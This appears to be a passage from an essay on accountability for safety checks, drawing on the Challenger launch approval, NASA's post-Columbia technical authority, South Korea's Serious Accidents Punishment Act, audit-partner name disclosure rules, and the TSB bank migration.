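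According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, errors were rarer and less serious when nurses voluntarily double-checked a dose. These nurses may have paid more attention because they had chosen to do the check. They may also have been more careful to begin with, or had more time that day.

Second checks may be better at catching a forgotten dose than a wrong one. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking to a 30% lower risk of a patient missing a dose, since a colleague who comes to check a drug will notice if nobody has given it. The same paper cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most studies in that review had not established whether the second check was independent, so they could not show how well independent checks work.

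The second nurse would have to read the prescription and work out the dose before hearing her colleague's answer. In a software team, a second engineer would have to run the test before seeing Dana's result. A second signature beneath Dana's would satisfy a rule that two people must check, but it would be closer to the primed checks that Westbrook and colleagues found ineffective.

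## Launch approval at NASA and executive liability in South Korea

Hospital staff can sign every checklist without doing the checks. Before NASA's Challenger launch, by contrast, engineers did examine the hazard and warned against flying, but a manager signed the approval anyway. South Korea has tried placing accountability at the top of the hierarchy. Since 2022, executives there can be imprisoned if a worker dies because the executives neglected safety, although few of them would ever carry out a check themselves.

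### The evening before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed how NASA had approved the flight. Each contractor first certified in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready, and then progressively higher levels of NASA reviewed the whole. Morton Thiokol made the solid rocket motors, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. Joseph Kilminster, the vice president who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, signed its certificate on 9 January. Neither that certificate nor any other document in the readiness reviews mentioned a problem with the O-rings.

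After inspectors found erosion on a seal in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a formal constraint on further launches. He waived it six times in a row. The officials above him who gave final launch approval did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the night in Florida would be exceptionally cold. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, obtained a forecast of 26°F (−3°C) for launch time. He testified to the commission that he asked for engineers, not programme managers, to make the decision about the cold.

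NASA and Thiokol discussed the forecast by telephone that evening. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had blown past some of the primary seals. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below that temperature. The evidence was incomplete, because gas had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, couldn't quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy then asked Kilminster, who said he could not recommend launching.

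Thiokol's staff asked to leave the call for five minutes and were gone for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without polling the engineers. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove the motor would fail, which nobody could do.

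At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke up. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed it and faxed it to Florida and Alabama.

McDonald had argued with the NASA managers beside him during the break, and he kept arguing after the call. He told them that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. They replied that this was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. In the usual telling, NASA asked McDonald to sign the recommendation, he refused, and Kilminster signed instead. Mulloy told the commission that he knew of no such request and that it would have been unusual, because Kilminster signed all of Thiokol's readiness documents.

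### What the signature did and did not prevent

Requiring Thiokol's signature gave the company nearly a veto. Hardy had said he would not launch without its agreement, and the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office had advised his boss that NASA should not launch if Thiokol kept objecting. The requirement also left a record, so investigators knew who had signed for Thiokol.

But the veto belonged to the company, and someone other than McDonald could exercise it. Whether or not anyone asked him to sign, his objection could not stop the launch as long as Kilminster was willing to approve it. Dana would be in the same position if her manager could approve a release she had refused. Her refusal would lead to an awkward conversation with the manager and a delay of perhaps ten minutes. It could stop the release only if the rules barred anyone else from signing for her, or at least required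 the disagreement to go to someone outside the team.

Kilminster was a named person with the authority to say no, and he had done so earlier that evening, but he lacked independence. He ran the programme that NASA was paying for, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". The managers disputed parts of this. Mason said that NASA's sharp remarks hadn't made much difference to his own thinking. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, but McDonald testified at an earlier commission hearing that NASA had directed a reassessment because it found the first recommendation unacceptable. Even on the managers' account, Kilminster was responsible both for signing for safety and for keeping the customer content.

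McDonald argued for delay even though he, too, answered for the motor's cost and schedule as well as its technical performance, so independence doesn't fully explain who objected. His remark about a board of inquiry suggests that he was already imagining having to justify himself. That fits the finding by Mosier's group that pilots who felt accountable checked more. An organisation can't count on the right person feeling that way at the right time, but it can more easily choose someone whose budget doesn't depend on the decision.

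The signed fax may even have made it easier to stop worrying. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, saw it at about five in the morning. When the commission asked why he hadn't passed on Thiokol's initial objection, he replied that he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the cold would not matter much. He also said that he would have objected had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. That is easy to say afterwards, but he could not have learned of their opposition from the fax, which carried one signature and mentioned no dissent.

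The officials with the final say did not hear about the argument. Mulloy and his boss telephoned one of them, Arnold Aldrich, shortly before midnight to discuss whether ships could recover the spent boosters in rough seas, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled at his level and believed NASA's rules didn't require him to report it.

The requirement ensured that somebody at Thiokol took formal responsibility for the recommendation, but not that this person agreed with the engineers or that the people relying on the signature knew the engineers disagreed. Dana's company could easily fix the second problem by adding a box to the release form for unresolved objections, with the objectors' names. The first problem is harder to fix and requires changing who reports to whom.

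### An authority outside the shuttle programme

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The Rogers Commission had earlier criticised the agency's "silent safety" system for lacking resources, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) wrote that it had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, quite unlike that system, but found a safety culture "straining to hold together", with overconfident and often bureaucratic managers.

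The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers outside the shuttle programme with power over its technical standards. Spaceflight Now reproduced the board's list of proposed powers, several of which correspond to things that had gone wrong before Challenger.

| Before Challenger | Power for the new authority |
|---|---|
| The booster manager waived his own launch constraint six times | Only the authority may grant waivers from technical standards |
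| The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports went up | The authority decides what counts as an anomalous event |
| Contractors and project managers certified readiness, and higher officials relied on them | The authority verifies launch readiness independently |

NASA headquarters was to fund the authority directly, and the authority was to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Even an honest programme manager who wants to launch on time has an interest in concluding that a worn seal is acceptable, so the board wanted somebody without that interest to decide.

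Everyone involved already knew that Mulloy was responsible for the boosters. The board's remedy went well beyond naming a person, because it took certain decisions away from the people who were accountable for the schedule. AI developers that give a safety officer authority to stop a release also have to decide who controls that officer's budget.

The board also recommended that NASA prepare a detailed plan for the authority and report to Congress annually. By March 2004, according to NASA's implementation plan, the agency had formed an Engineering and Safety Center that did independent tests, analysis and reviews. It then set up an Independent Technical Authority. The task group that assessed NASA's readiness to resume flights judged that this met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a statement published by SpaceRef.

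The task group could judge whether the authority existed and had the right formal powers. The authority's effect on safety is much harder to establish, because NASA launched few shuttles and rarely lost one. A better test would be to count how often the authority refused a waiver that a programme manager wanted, and to record what happened next. If it never refused one, either all the requests were sound or the authority was independent in name only.

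### Whom South Korea makes liable

The Korean approach penalizes people with plenty of authority. South Korea had a serious problem with deaths at work. Kang (2022), in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*, reports 828 accidental deaths among about 19 million insured workers in 2021, or 4.31 per 100,000, nearly three times the 2018 rate in fifteen EU countries.

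The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) places criminal liability on the owner of a business or its "responsible managing officer". This officer is either the person who represents the business and has general control of it, or someone who takes charge of safety and health "in a corresponding manner". Under the second part of this definition, a company could appoint a safety chief and argue that this person is the one liable. Whether that would be fair depends on whether the safety chief controls the budget.

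The officer's duties are managerial and don't include inspecting scaffolding. The officer must set up and run a safety management system with the necessary staff and budget, prevent accidents from recurring, comply with improvement orders from the authorities, and take the managerial steps needed to meet other safety laws. These duties extend to contractors' workers if the company actually controls the place or equipment involved.

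| Result of neglecting these duties | Penalty for the executive | Maximum fine for the company |
|---|---|---|
| A worker dies | At least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), or both | 5 billion won |
| One accident injures two or more workers who need at least six months' treatment, or one hazard gives three or more workers a listed disease within a year | Up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 100 million won | 1 billion won |

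A repeat offence within five years can raise the executive's penalty by half. The company is not fined if it took proper care to prevent the violation. Courts can award victims up to five times their losses if the violation was intentional or grossly negligent.

The penalties apply only after someone has died or suffered serious harm, so an executive who neglects every duty faces no punishment under these provisions if no such harm occurs. Financial regulators can act without waiting for a death, as one did when it fined a bank's technology chief. After an accident, the executive's best defence is evidence of having fulfilled the duties beforehand, so executives benefit from keeping good records as well as from preventing accidents.

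The Act came into force in January 2022 for businesses with 50 or more employees and for construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. It was extended to smaller businesses and projects in January 2024, adding about 837,000 businesses according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024). Businesses with fewer than five employees remain exempt. The two-year delay excluded most of the workplaces with serious accidents. Asia Economy's *80% of Companies with Major Accidents Last Year Applied Legal Grace Period* reports that 539 of the 671 workplaces with such accidents in 2020 had fewer than 50 employees.

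### Deaths since the Act

The labour ministry counts deaths in accidents that it investigates for possible safety violations. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Kyunghyang Shinmun. The unofficial 2021 figure comes from *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*, a press report on the same release, and the 2024 figure comes from a legal column by Jeong (2026).

| Year | Who was covered | Deaths | Change |
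|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Nobody | 683 | |
| 2022 | Businesses with 50 or more employees | 644 | −5.7% |
| 2023 | Businesses with 50 or more employees | 598 | −7.1% |
| 2024 | Businesses with five or more employees | 589 | −1.5% |

Jeong gives somewhat lower figures for the two earlier years, 623 and 597, but the overall pattern is similar.

Deaths fell by about 4.8% a year between 2021 and 2024, but they had already been falling before the Act. In Kang's figures, which cover more deaths than the ministry's, they fell from 964 in 2017 to 828 in 2021, or about 3.7% a year. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but there is no sign of a sharp break when executives became liable.

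The details for 2023 don't clearly show that the Act reduced deaths either. Deaths fell both in workplaces with 50 or more employees, which the Act covered, and in smaller ones, which it mostly did not. Construction accounted for 38 of the 46 fewer deaths, and manufacturing for only one. The drop in construction deaths could reflect safer sites or less building.

Hyewon Park, Misong Woo and Wanhyung Lee tried to separate the effect of the Act from these trends in a study for the American Journal of Industrial Medicine. They used difference-in-differences on national statistics for 2017 to 2023, comparing enterprises that the Act covered from 2022 with those it did not yet cover. They found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths nationwide. In construction, the rate of occupational disease fell significantly in covered enterprises relative to the others (coefficient −0.067,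 p < 0.015).

The disease result deserves some caution. Park, Woo and Lee examined three outcomes by industry. Even if the Act had no effect, ten independent comparisons would have a 14% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.015. Many occupational diseases also take years to develop, so a fall within two years might reflect fewer diagnoses or claims as well as healthier workers.

The absence of a significant fall in deaths is also weak evidence. In 2020 only 132 workplaces with 50 or more employees had serious accidents. If accidents are roughly independent, a yearly count of that size will vary by about 11 or 12 (9%) by chance. A real improvement of 10% could easily go undetected in two years of data.

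The comparison may also understate the effect because the two groups weren't fully separate. A large company must protect its contractors' workers on sites it controls, and some of those contractors are small. The Act can also cover small sites. In January 2026 the South Korean Supreme Court rejected the argument that a factory was exempt because it had fewer than 50 regular workers. If statisticians counted such workplaces as unaffected, any benefit to them would shrink the estimated difference. Small firms that prepared early could also have shrunk it, though employers' surveys suggest that few did.

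Even perfect figures on deaths would be only an indirect measure of whether companies did their safety checks. Suppose a proper inspection would prevent 30% of fatal accidents, and the Act raised the share of sites that carry one out from 60% to 80%. That would be a large gain in compliance, but deaths would fall by only about 7%, too little for a study like this one to detect reliably. Deaths could also fall because of a quiet year in construction, even if inspections didn't improve.

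### Safety work or paperwork

Most of the available evidence on compliance comes from asking people who have a stake in the answer. Inspectors' records of what people did on site before and after the Act would be better evidence.

In the most useful survey, the research institute of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (2025) questioned 160 safety representatives from unions and 205 safety staff from management.

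| Answer | Union side | Management side |
|---|---|---|
| The Act helped improve the safety management system | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| It did not | 12.5% | 16.6% |
| The system works better than before the Act | 36.3% | 42.5% |
| It does not | 16.1% | 16.9% |

Management's staff were at least as positive about the law as the unions' representatives, which eases the concern that a union institute might favour a law that punishes executives. Still, fewer than half of either group saw an improvement, and safety staff on both sides may like a law that makes their work more important.

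The institute also studied five workplaces in depth. Executives there had become more concerned about safety and given it more staff and money, and safety departments had gained authority. Work intensity had hardly changed, and the researchers saw little union involvement in planning the safety system. In the survey, both sides tended to answer negatively when asked about a stronger right for workers to stop dangerous work.

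These answers suggest that the threat changed what executives directly control. They can approve a budget or hire safety staff from head office, but they can't see that a guard rail is loose on a particular morning, and the person who can see it may be unable to stop the job. At Thiokol, too, the engineers understood the hazard but the managers made the decision. *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) reaches a related conclusion with a game-theoretic model, in which making executives more liable does not guarantee fewer accidents and the effect also depends on how much control executives have over workers.

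Critics say that companies responded mainly by protecting the boss. Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported this complaint in March 2022, when the Act was only weeks old and investigations of several large companies had alarmed the rest. Companies do have a reason to prepare such files, which help in court even if they don't make the site safer. But the complaint doesn't establish how common the practice was, and an executive needs some documents to run a safety system for thousands of workers. A document serves that purpose only if someone uses it before an accident, for instance to decide which machine to repair first.

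A survey after the first year is similarly ambiguous. Choi's *One Year Since Implementation* reports that the share of companies that considered themselves able to respond to the law rose from 31% to 61%, though four in ten still did not understand it. A company could consider itself able to respond because it had made its machinery safer or because it had hired a better lawyer.

### How employers and the government read the results

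Employers have objected mainly that the duties are too broad and vague. In a survey taken before the Act came into force, 63% of companies expected it to have no effect on accidents, according to Asia Economy's *6 out of 10 Companies Say "Serious Accident Punishment Act Should Be Amended"*. Companies' most common reason for wanting amendments was that the Act imposed obligations beyond what owners and managers could be responsible for. Many also wanted penalties for workers who ignore safety rules. That demand serves employers' interests, but, like Park and Hahn's model, it raises the problem that executives answer for conduct they only partly control.

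Small firms said they lacked people and money. When parliament failed to postpone the 2024 extension, Asia Economy's *8.3 Million Jobs at 830,000 Small Businesses at Risk* cited a survey by a small-business federation in which 80% of firms with fewer than 50 employees said they were unprepared. In another survey, 96.8% of specialist construction firms had taken no measures to comply. Firms lobbying for a delay have reason to exaggerate, but if these answers are roughly right, the threat of prison two years ahead had led few small builders to act. Stricter safety regulation may also discourage companies from long-term environmental and social investment, according to a study by Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo reported in Asia Economy.

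In 2022 the government was preparing to rely less on punishment and more on safety systems that managers and workers design together, according to *Accident act ineffective so far as top-down approach limited*. When deaths fell in 2023, the labour ministry declined to credit the Act. By September 2025, under President Lee Jae Myung, the government was proposing stronger sanctions again. Companies with three or more deaths in a year would pay at least 3 billion won and up to 5% of their operating profit (*Tougher punishments for industrial accidents, but prevention still lacking*, 2025). By July 2026, Jeong reports, the Supreme Court's Sentencing Commission had begun to prepare guidelines for judges in cases under the Act.

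*South Korea proposes amendments to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* (Aoki, 2026) describes a bill introduced in February 2026 that would require companies to submit the results of their own safety inspections, with particular attention to workplaces that have had serious accidents. Its sponsors argue that fatal accidents have not fallen enough under the existing law. If officials compared the submissions with what they found on surprise visits, they could learn before a fatal accident whether companies were doing the checks. If officials only collected the submissions, the requirement would just add to companies' paperwork.

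## Publishing the name of the auditor in charge

The Korean law both gave executives new duties and threatened them with prison, so its results can't show what naming them alone would have done. A US rule for auditors comes closer to testing that. A company listed on a US stock exchange must have an outside accounting firm examine its accounts, and a senior member there, the engagement partner, leads the audit. Before 2017, partners already answered to their firms for each audit, and a bad audit could lead to a regulator's penalty or a lawsuit. The published audit report named only the firm, but the new rule let the public find out the partner's name as well.

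The rule only let more people see which partner was in charge of an audit. It gave partners no new task, no new authority and, by design, little or no new risk of punishment. Dana would be in a similar position if she had run the tests for years, with a manager reading every result, and her company then began to list her name on its website.

### From a signature to a form

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, suggested in 2009 that partners sign the audit report themselves. It thought signing would make them feel more accountable. A group representing large investors agreed. Accounting firms replied that partners already guarded their reputations, and that naming them in the report would expose them to more lawsuits.

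After six years of argument, the PCAOB settled on Rule 3211, which requires the accounting firm to name the partner on a separate Form AP. The rule applies to audit reports issued from 31 January 2017. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet*, the firm normally has 35 days to file the form after the audit report first appears in an official filing, and the names go into a searchable online database with an identity number for each partner. Steven Harris, a board member who would have preferred a signature, called the form a compromise.

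The form was mainly meant to avoid new legal liability. The *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules* (2016) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that naming partners in the audit report could have made them liable for errors in the documents companies file to sell shares. Putting the name on Form AP avoids this, although the PCAOB could not promise that the rule would never affect a lawsuit. The partner's risk of punishment therefore stayed about the same, which makes the rule a cleaner test of the effect of publicity.

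The PCAOB expected publicity to work through reputation. "Auditing is a business about reputation," its chairman, James Doty, said in the announcement (PCAOB, 2015). With the database, an investor could find out that the partner who approved one company's accounts had also approved accounts at another company that turned out to be wrong.

### The first American audits with a public name

In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) compared companies whose auditors signed their reports between 31 January and 29 June 2017 with the same companies a year earlier. They ended the period there because another requirement, to name any other accounting firms that had worked on the audit, took effect the next day.

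For a difference-in-differences comparison, Cunningham and colleagues also needed companies that the rule did not affect. Some large companies had already revealed the partner's name by posting online a recording or transcript of their annual shareholders' meeting, which partners often attend. A search of the websites of companies in the S&P 1500, a US stock index, found 167 that had named the partner this way in 2016. If publicity makes partners more careful, these partners should already have been more careful. However, few people may play back a shareholders' meeting. If those partners hardly felt exposed, Form AP could have changed their behaviour too, and the comparison would miss that change.

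Another comparison used companies whose auditors signed between July 2016 and 30 January 2017, just before the rule took effect. Its weakness is that partners can have several clients, so a partner who signed an audit in December might already have been expecting to be named on a form for another client in March.

Outsiders can't directly observe how good an audit was, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for signs that an auditor had accepted questionable accounts. One sign is large discretionary accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before cash changes hands, such as a sale on credit. A statistical model predicts their normal level from the company's sales growth and its property and equipment, and the discretionary part is the remainder. A large remainder in either direction suggests that managers adjusted the profit and the auditor accepted it. Another measure,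 the F-score, is the predicted chance that a company's accounts contain a misstatement, divided by the average chance.

Auditors also give an opinion on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate. Cunningham and colleagues used a model to pick out the 10% of companies most likely to have a serious weakness, and counted an opinion as wrong if it disagreed with the model. This measure is crude because an auditor who finds a real weakness the model missed is counted as wrong. Later corrections to the accounts would be better evidence, but companies announced them an average of 786 days after the start of the period being corrected, too late for a study of the rule's first year.

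For the first three measures in the table, a lower figure means a better audit.

| Measure | Change from the year before | Change relative to companies that had already named the partner | Change relative to companies audited just before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals, as a percentage of assets | −0.5 points | −0.3 points | 0.0 points |
| F-score | −0.045 | +0.009 | +0.017 |
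| Wrong opinions on internal controls | +1.5 points | +1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Audit fees | +3.9% | +4.7% | −0.9% |

Of the four changes from the year before, only the 4.7% rise in fees remains statistically significant after comparison with other companies, and only against one of the two groups. Without that comparison, all four are significant, though the one in accruals only at the 10% level, and they suggest that the rule improved audits in two ways, worsened them in another and raised their price. But at companies audited shortly before the rule, accruals also fell by 0.5 points and the F-score by 0.065, although no form had published their partners' names.

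Burke and colleagues (2018), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, compared the rule's first year with the year before and found lower accruals, faster reports and higher fees. They read these changes as consistent with the PCAOB's argument about accountability. But the figures for companies just outside the rule suggest that at least the fall in accruals would probably have happened without the rule.

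Publicity may still have had an effect, even though there was no significant improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accruals, relative to companies that had already named their partners, runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.4, and a fall of 1.9 points would be a worthwhile improvement.

One of the nine measures of quality that Cunningham and colleagues tried did improve relative to both groups. Companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings than good news, though accounting researchers dispute whether the measure captures this. With nine independent measures, there is a 37% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck, but this one passed a 1% test in one of the comparisons, so luck is not an especially good explanation.

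Accruals also fell more at companies with known weaknesses in their internal controls and at companies more likely to be sued. Cunningham and colleagues made about 80 comparisons between types of client and auditor. Nine were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about eight. The result for companies with weak controls deserves more weight than that count suggests, because it was significant at the 1% level against both comparison groups. It is also plausible, since partners have the most reason to worry about their reputations where a mistake is most likely to be discovered.

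### The British signature

British audit partners have had to sign the audit report in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that accruals then fell and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, according to a summary in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*. This may mean that fewer companies were adjusting profits to reach a target. The study also found higher audit fees.

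A before-and-after comparison would be especially risky here because the last unsigned reports covered the worst months of the financial crisis. Companies writing off losses in a crisis may have unusual accruals, which would shrink as conditions settled whether or not anyone signed the report. Carcello and Li therefore also compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. The British companies' discretionary accruals fell by 4.1 points relative to a comparison group. This is much better evidence, though it still assumes that the crisis and recovery affected accounts similarly across countries.

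An effect of 4.1 points lies well outside the confidence interval for the American rule. Chan Li worked on both studies, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from rival camps of researchers. The results may differ because British partners sign the report itself, while American partners are named on a form that few readers of the report will open. British auditors also faced less legal risk, because the United Kingdom did not allow class-action lawsuits, so being named publicly may have increased the pressure on them more than it did for American auditors.

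Partners in the Netherlands also had to start signing, and research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found no substantial change in audit quality there, which weakens the case for signatures. In *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment*, Liu (2017) found that financial analysts had better information about British companies after the signature rule, partly because audits had improved. But that study covers the same country and rule, so the crisis could have distorted its results too.

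### Waiting longer for an effect

One year of published names may be too short for reputations to form. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (John and Liu, 2021) compared American audits with British ones for up to three years before and after the American rule. British partners were signing throughout, so their situation did not change. The study found that the quality and cost of American audits generally rose. One of its measures was the probability that a company would restate its accounts, which is closer to audit failure than an F-score.

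Cunningham and colleagues had also tried a British comparison group and found no significant difference after one year. The longer period may have allowed a slow effect to appear, but it also includes other changes. American firms had to name other participants in the audit from June 2017, and to write a fuller audit report for financial years ending from mid-December that year. Either change could have improved audits even if naming the partner had no effect. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their standard measure of accruals was already moving differently in the two countries before the rule, so they replaced it for this comparison. Such differences can grow over three years.

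*Investor reaction to the audit engagement partner disclosure rule* (Park, 2021) infers from share-price reactions to news about the rule's likely adoption that investors expected its benefits to exceed its costs, particularly at companies with high audit risk. But investors made little visible use of the names. Cunningham and colleagues cite early evidence from Doxey and colleagues (2018) of no significant trading around the filing of the forms, even when a company had changed partners. They also cite an experiment by Lambert and colleagues (2018), in which people were less willing to invest in a company when its audit partner had another client that had restated its accounts. Investors may care about a partner's record once they see it but seldom look it up. If so, the form makes partners easier to identify without exposing them to questions from investors.

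### A market with a five-cent penalty

Publishing names had a clearer effect in a laboratory. *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (Blay, Gooden and colleagues, 2019) describes an experimental market in which participants playing auditors could misreport. Some stayed anonymous, some knew the experimenters would disclose their names, and some also had to sign their reports. Auditors misreported less when their names were disclosed, and less still when they also had to sign. These effects came from participants who were more sensitive to social norms.

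The experiment's design helps explain why names mattered more there than on Form AP. The penalty for misreporting was five cents, according to *Experimental Examination of Audit Reporting Standards Data* (Gooden, 2025), which describes a follow-up experiment. Experiments of this type also repeatedly move participants between markets to reduce the influence of reputation. A named auditor in such a market has almost nothing to lose except other people's good opinion. A real partner already has to think about inspectors, the firm's own quality reviews and investors' lawyers, so publishing the partner's name adds proportionately much less pressure.

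The experiment therefore supports the American rule for a different reason from the PCAOB's. Doty was relying on reputation, which the experimenters tried to limit when they designed their market. They could also count false reports directly, while Cunningham and colleagues had to infer quality from noisy figures in companies' accounts, where a small improvement could easily go undetected. The extra benefit of signing needs more testing before anyone relies on it, especially as a journal has retracted a well-known 2012 paper on signatures and honesty.

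### More publicity for people already under scrutiny

Accounting firms had predicted that the American rule would change little because partners already felt accountable. The first-year results fit that prediction, but they would look the same if Form AP were too obscure for partners to care about. Cunningham and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. A signature might work if the problem is the form's obscurity, but it would be no more useful than the form if partners already feel about as accountable as they can. The British results suggest that a signature helps, but the Dutch results don't.

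Publishing the auditor's name would probably do little to improve compliance if her manager already reads her results and she faces a penalty for skipping a test. It might help more at a company where nobody reads the results, as long as somebody outside the company would notice a skipped test and ask her about it.

Publicity might even make colleagues check a partner's work less closely. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market*, a theoretical paper, points out that partners who share a reputation have a reason to monitor one another. Once the public can blame an individual, colleagues have less to lose from that person's bad audit. The paper suggests that higher fees, different incentives within the firm or outside inspection could make up for this. *Audit partner identification and audit quality* (Lee and Levine, 2020) also models the firm's choice of quality control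 alongside the partner's own incentives. Dana's colleagues, too, would have less reason to look for problems if any blame would fall on her. The American studies measured the accounts and the fees, not how closely partners watched each other. Naming could have made individual partners more careful and their colleagues less so, with little overall change in the audits.

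## Named officers for software safety in a bank and a health service

Two British regimes assign a named person to checks on software, but the role differs greatly between them. In the banking regime, a bank's technology chief sat on the executive committee, and the regulator could fine him. In the health service, a hospital's clinical safety officer often does the work alongside another job, and no outside body routinely checks whether it was done.

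### The Senior Managers regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It wrote in 2013 that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", as quoted in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. It runs the regime jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016.

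A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to its most senior posts. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that lists what that person answers for, and the bank keeps a map of who manages what. The bank itself must certify every year that more junior staff whose mistakes could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulators' rules. This is a form of process accountability, so a manager who does not take these steps breaks the rule even if nothing fails. In practice, though, a failure may determine whom the regulator investigates. The PRA opened the case described below because customers had lost access to their bank.

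### A supplier's letter at TSB

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB and wanted to move it onto Sabadell's own platform by the end of 2017. Carlos Abarca, who had been running Sabadell's Spanish IT subsidiary, joined TSB as chief information officer in October 2015. TSB then hired Sabadell's IT companies, known together as SABIS, to build, test and run the new platform.

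According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the migration, for TSB's relationship with SABIS, and for the risk that the move would make the bank's systems unstable. He therefore had to deliver the project and also judge whether SABIS, a supplier he had recently helped to run, was ready. The PRA did not find that he lacked integrity, but a bank that wanted an independent judgement of the supplier's readiness would have asked someone else to make it.

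Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move once, when testing ran late for the planned date of 5 November 2017. TSB then announced, almost a month before its board approved a new plan, that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. The new plan soon slipped too. In January 2018 the bank's risk team warned that an April move would probably depart from three of the principles TSB had adopted to limit the risk.

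TSB had other warnings. It had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had trouble with every one. A report that Abarca helped to produce in October 2017 found that testing had missed the faults behind some incidents, and that recovery was too slow. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest of the move.

TSB needed evidence that SABIS could operate the whole platform and that SABIS's 85 subcontractors had finished their work. TSB had no contracts with the subcontractors. SABIS considered four of them critical. On 4 April 2018 it asked those four to confirm that they were ready, and it wrote to Abarca the next day.

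| Document | Contents | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors' confirmations, 4–10 April | Confidence that their systems were ready | Proof that they had finished their tasks and tests |
| SABIS's letter, 5 April | Early test results, and confidence about the tests still to come | The confirmations themselves, one of which had not yet arrived |
| Abarca's attestation, 17 April | One paragraph stating that SABIS was prepared and that its word could be relied upon | The letter, and any account of how he had checked it |
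| Board papers, 18 April | 972 pages, including the attestation | The letter |

SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern" in the remaining tests. By the time the board met, Abarca had turned this forecast into a statement that the supplier was prepared. Thiokol's fax before the Challenger launch had a similar defect because managers higher up saw the signature but not the doubts behind it. SABIS finished the outstanding tests on 17 April, so Abarca could have asked for an updated letter before the board met the next day, but he didn't.

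The heads of TSB's other departments also signed attestations that they were ready. Apart from Abarca's extra paragraph, all the attestations were identical, so a director who read ten would have learned little more than from reading one. The identical wording doesn't prove that the signatories had skipped their checks, because TSB kept supporting evidence in an online data room.

TSB moved its systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but customers had trouble using online, mobile and telephone banking, and branch technology failed. Going back to Lloyds' systems was practically impossible. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully. The bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

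### Why the PRA fined him

The PRA fined Abarca in April 2023, almost five years after the migration. It concluded that he had relied too heavily on SABIS's letter, had not obtained enough evidence that SABIS and its subcontractors were ready, and had not made sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after the early problems. The fine was for these failings, not for the outage itself. The technical causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, but the PRA found that his failings had contributed significantly to the disruption.

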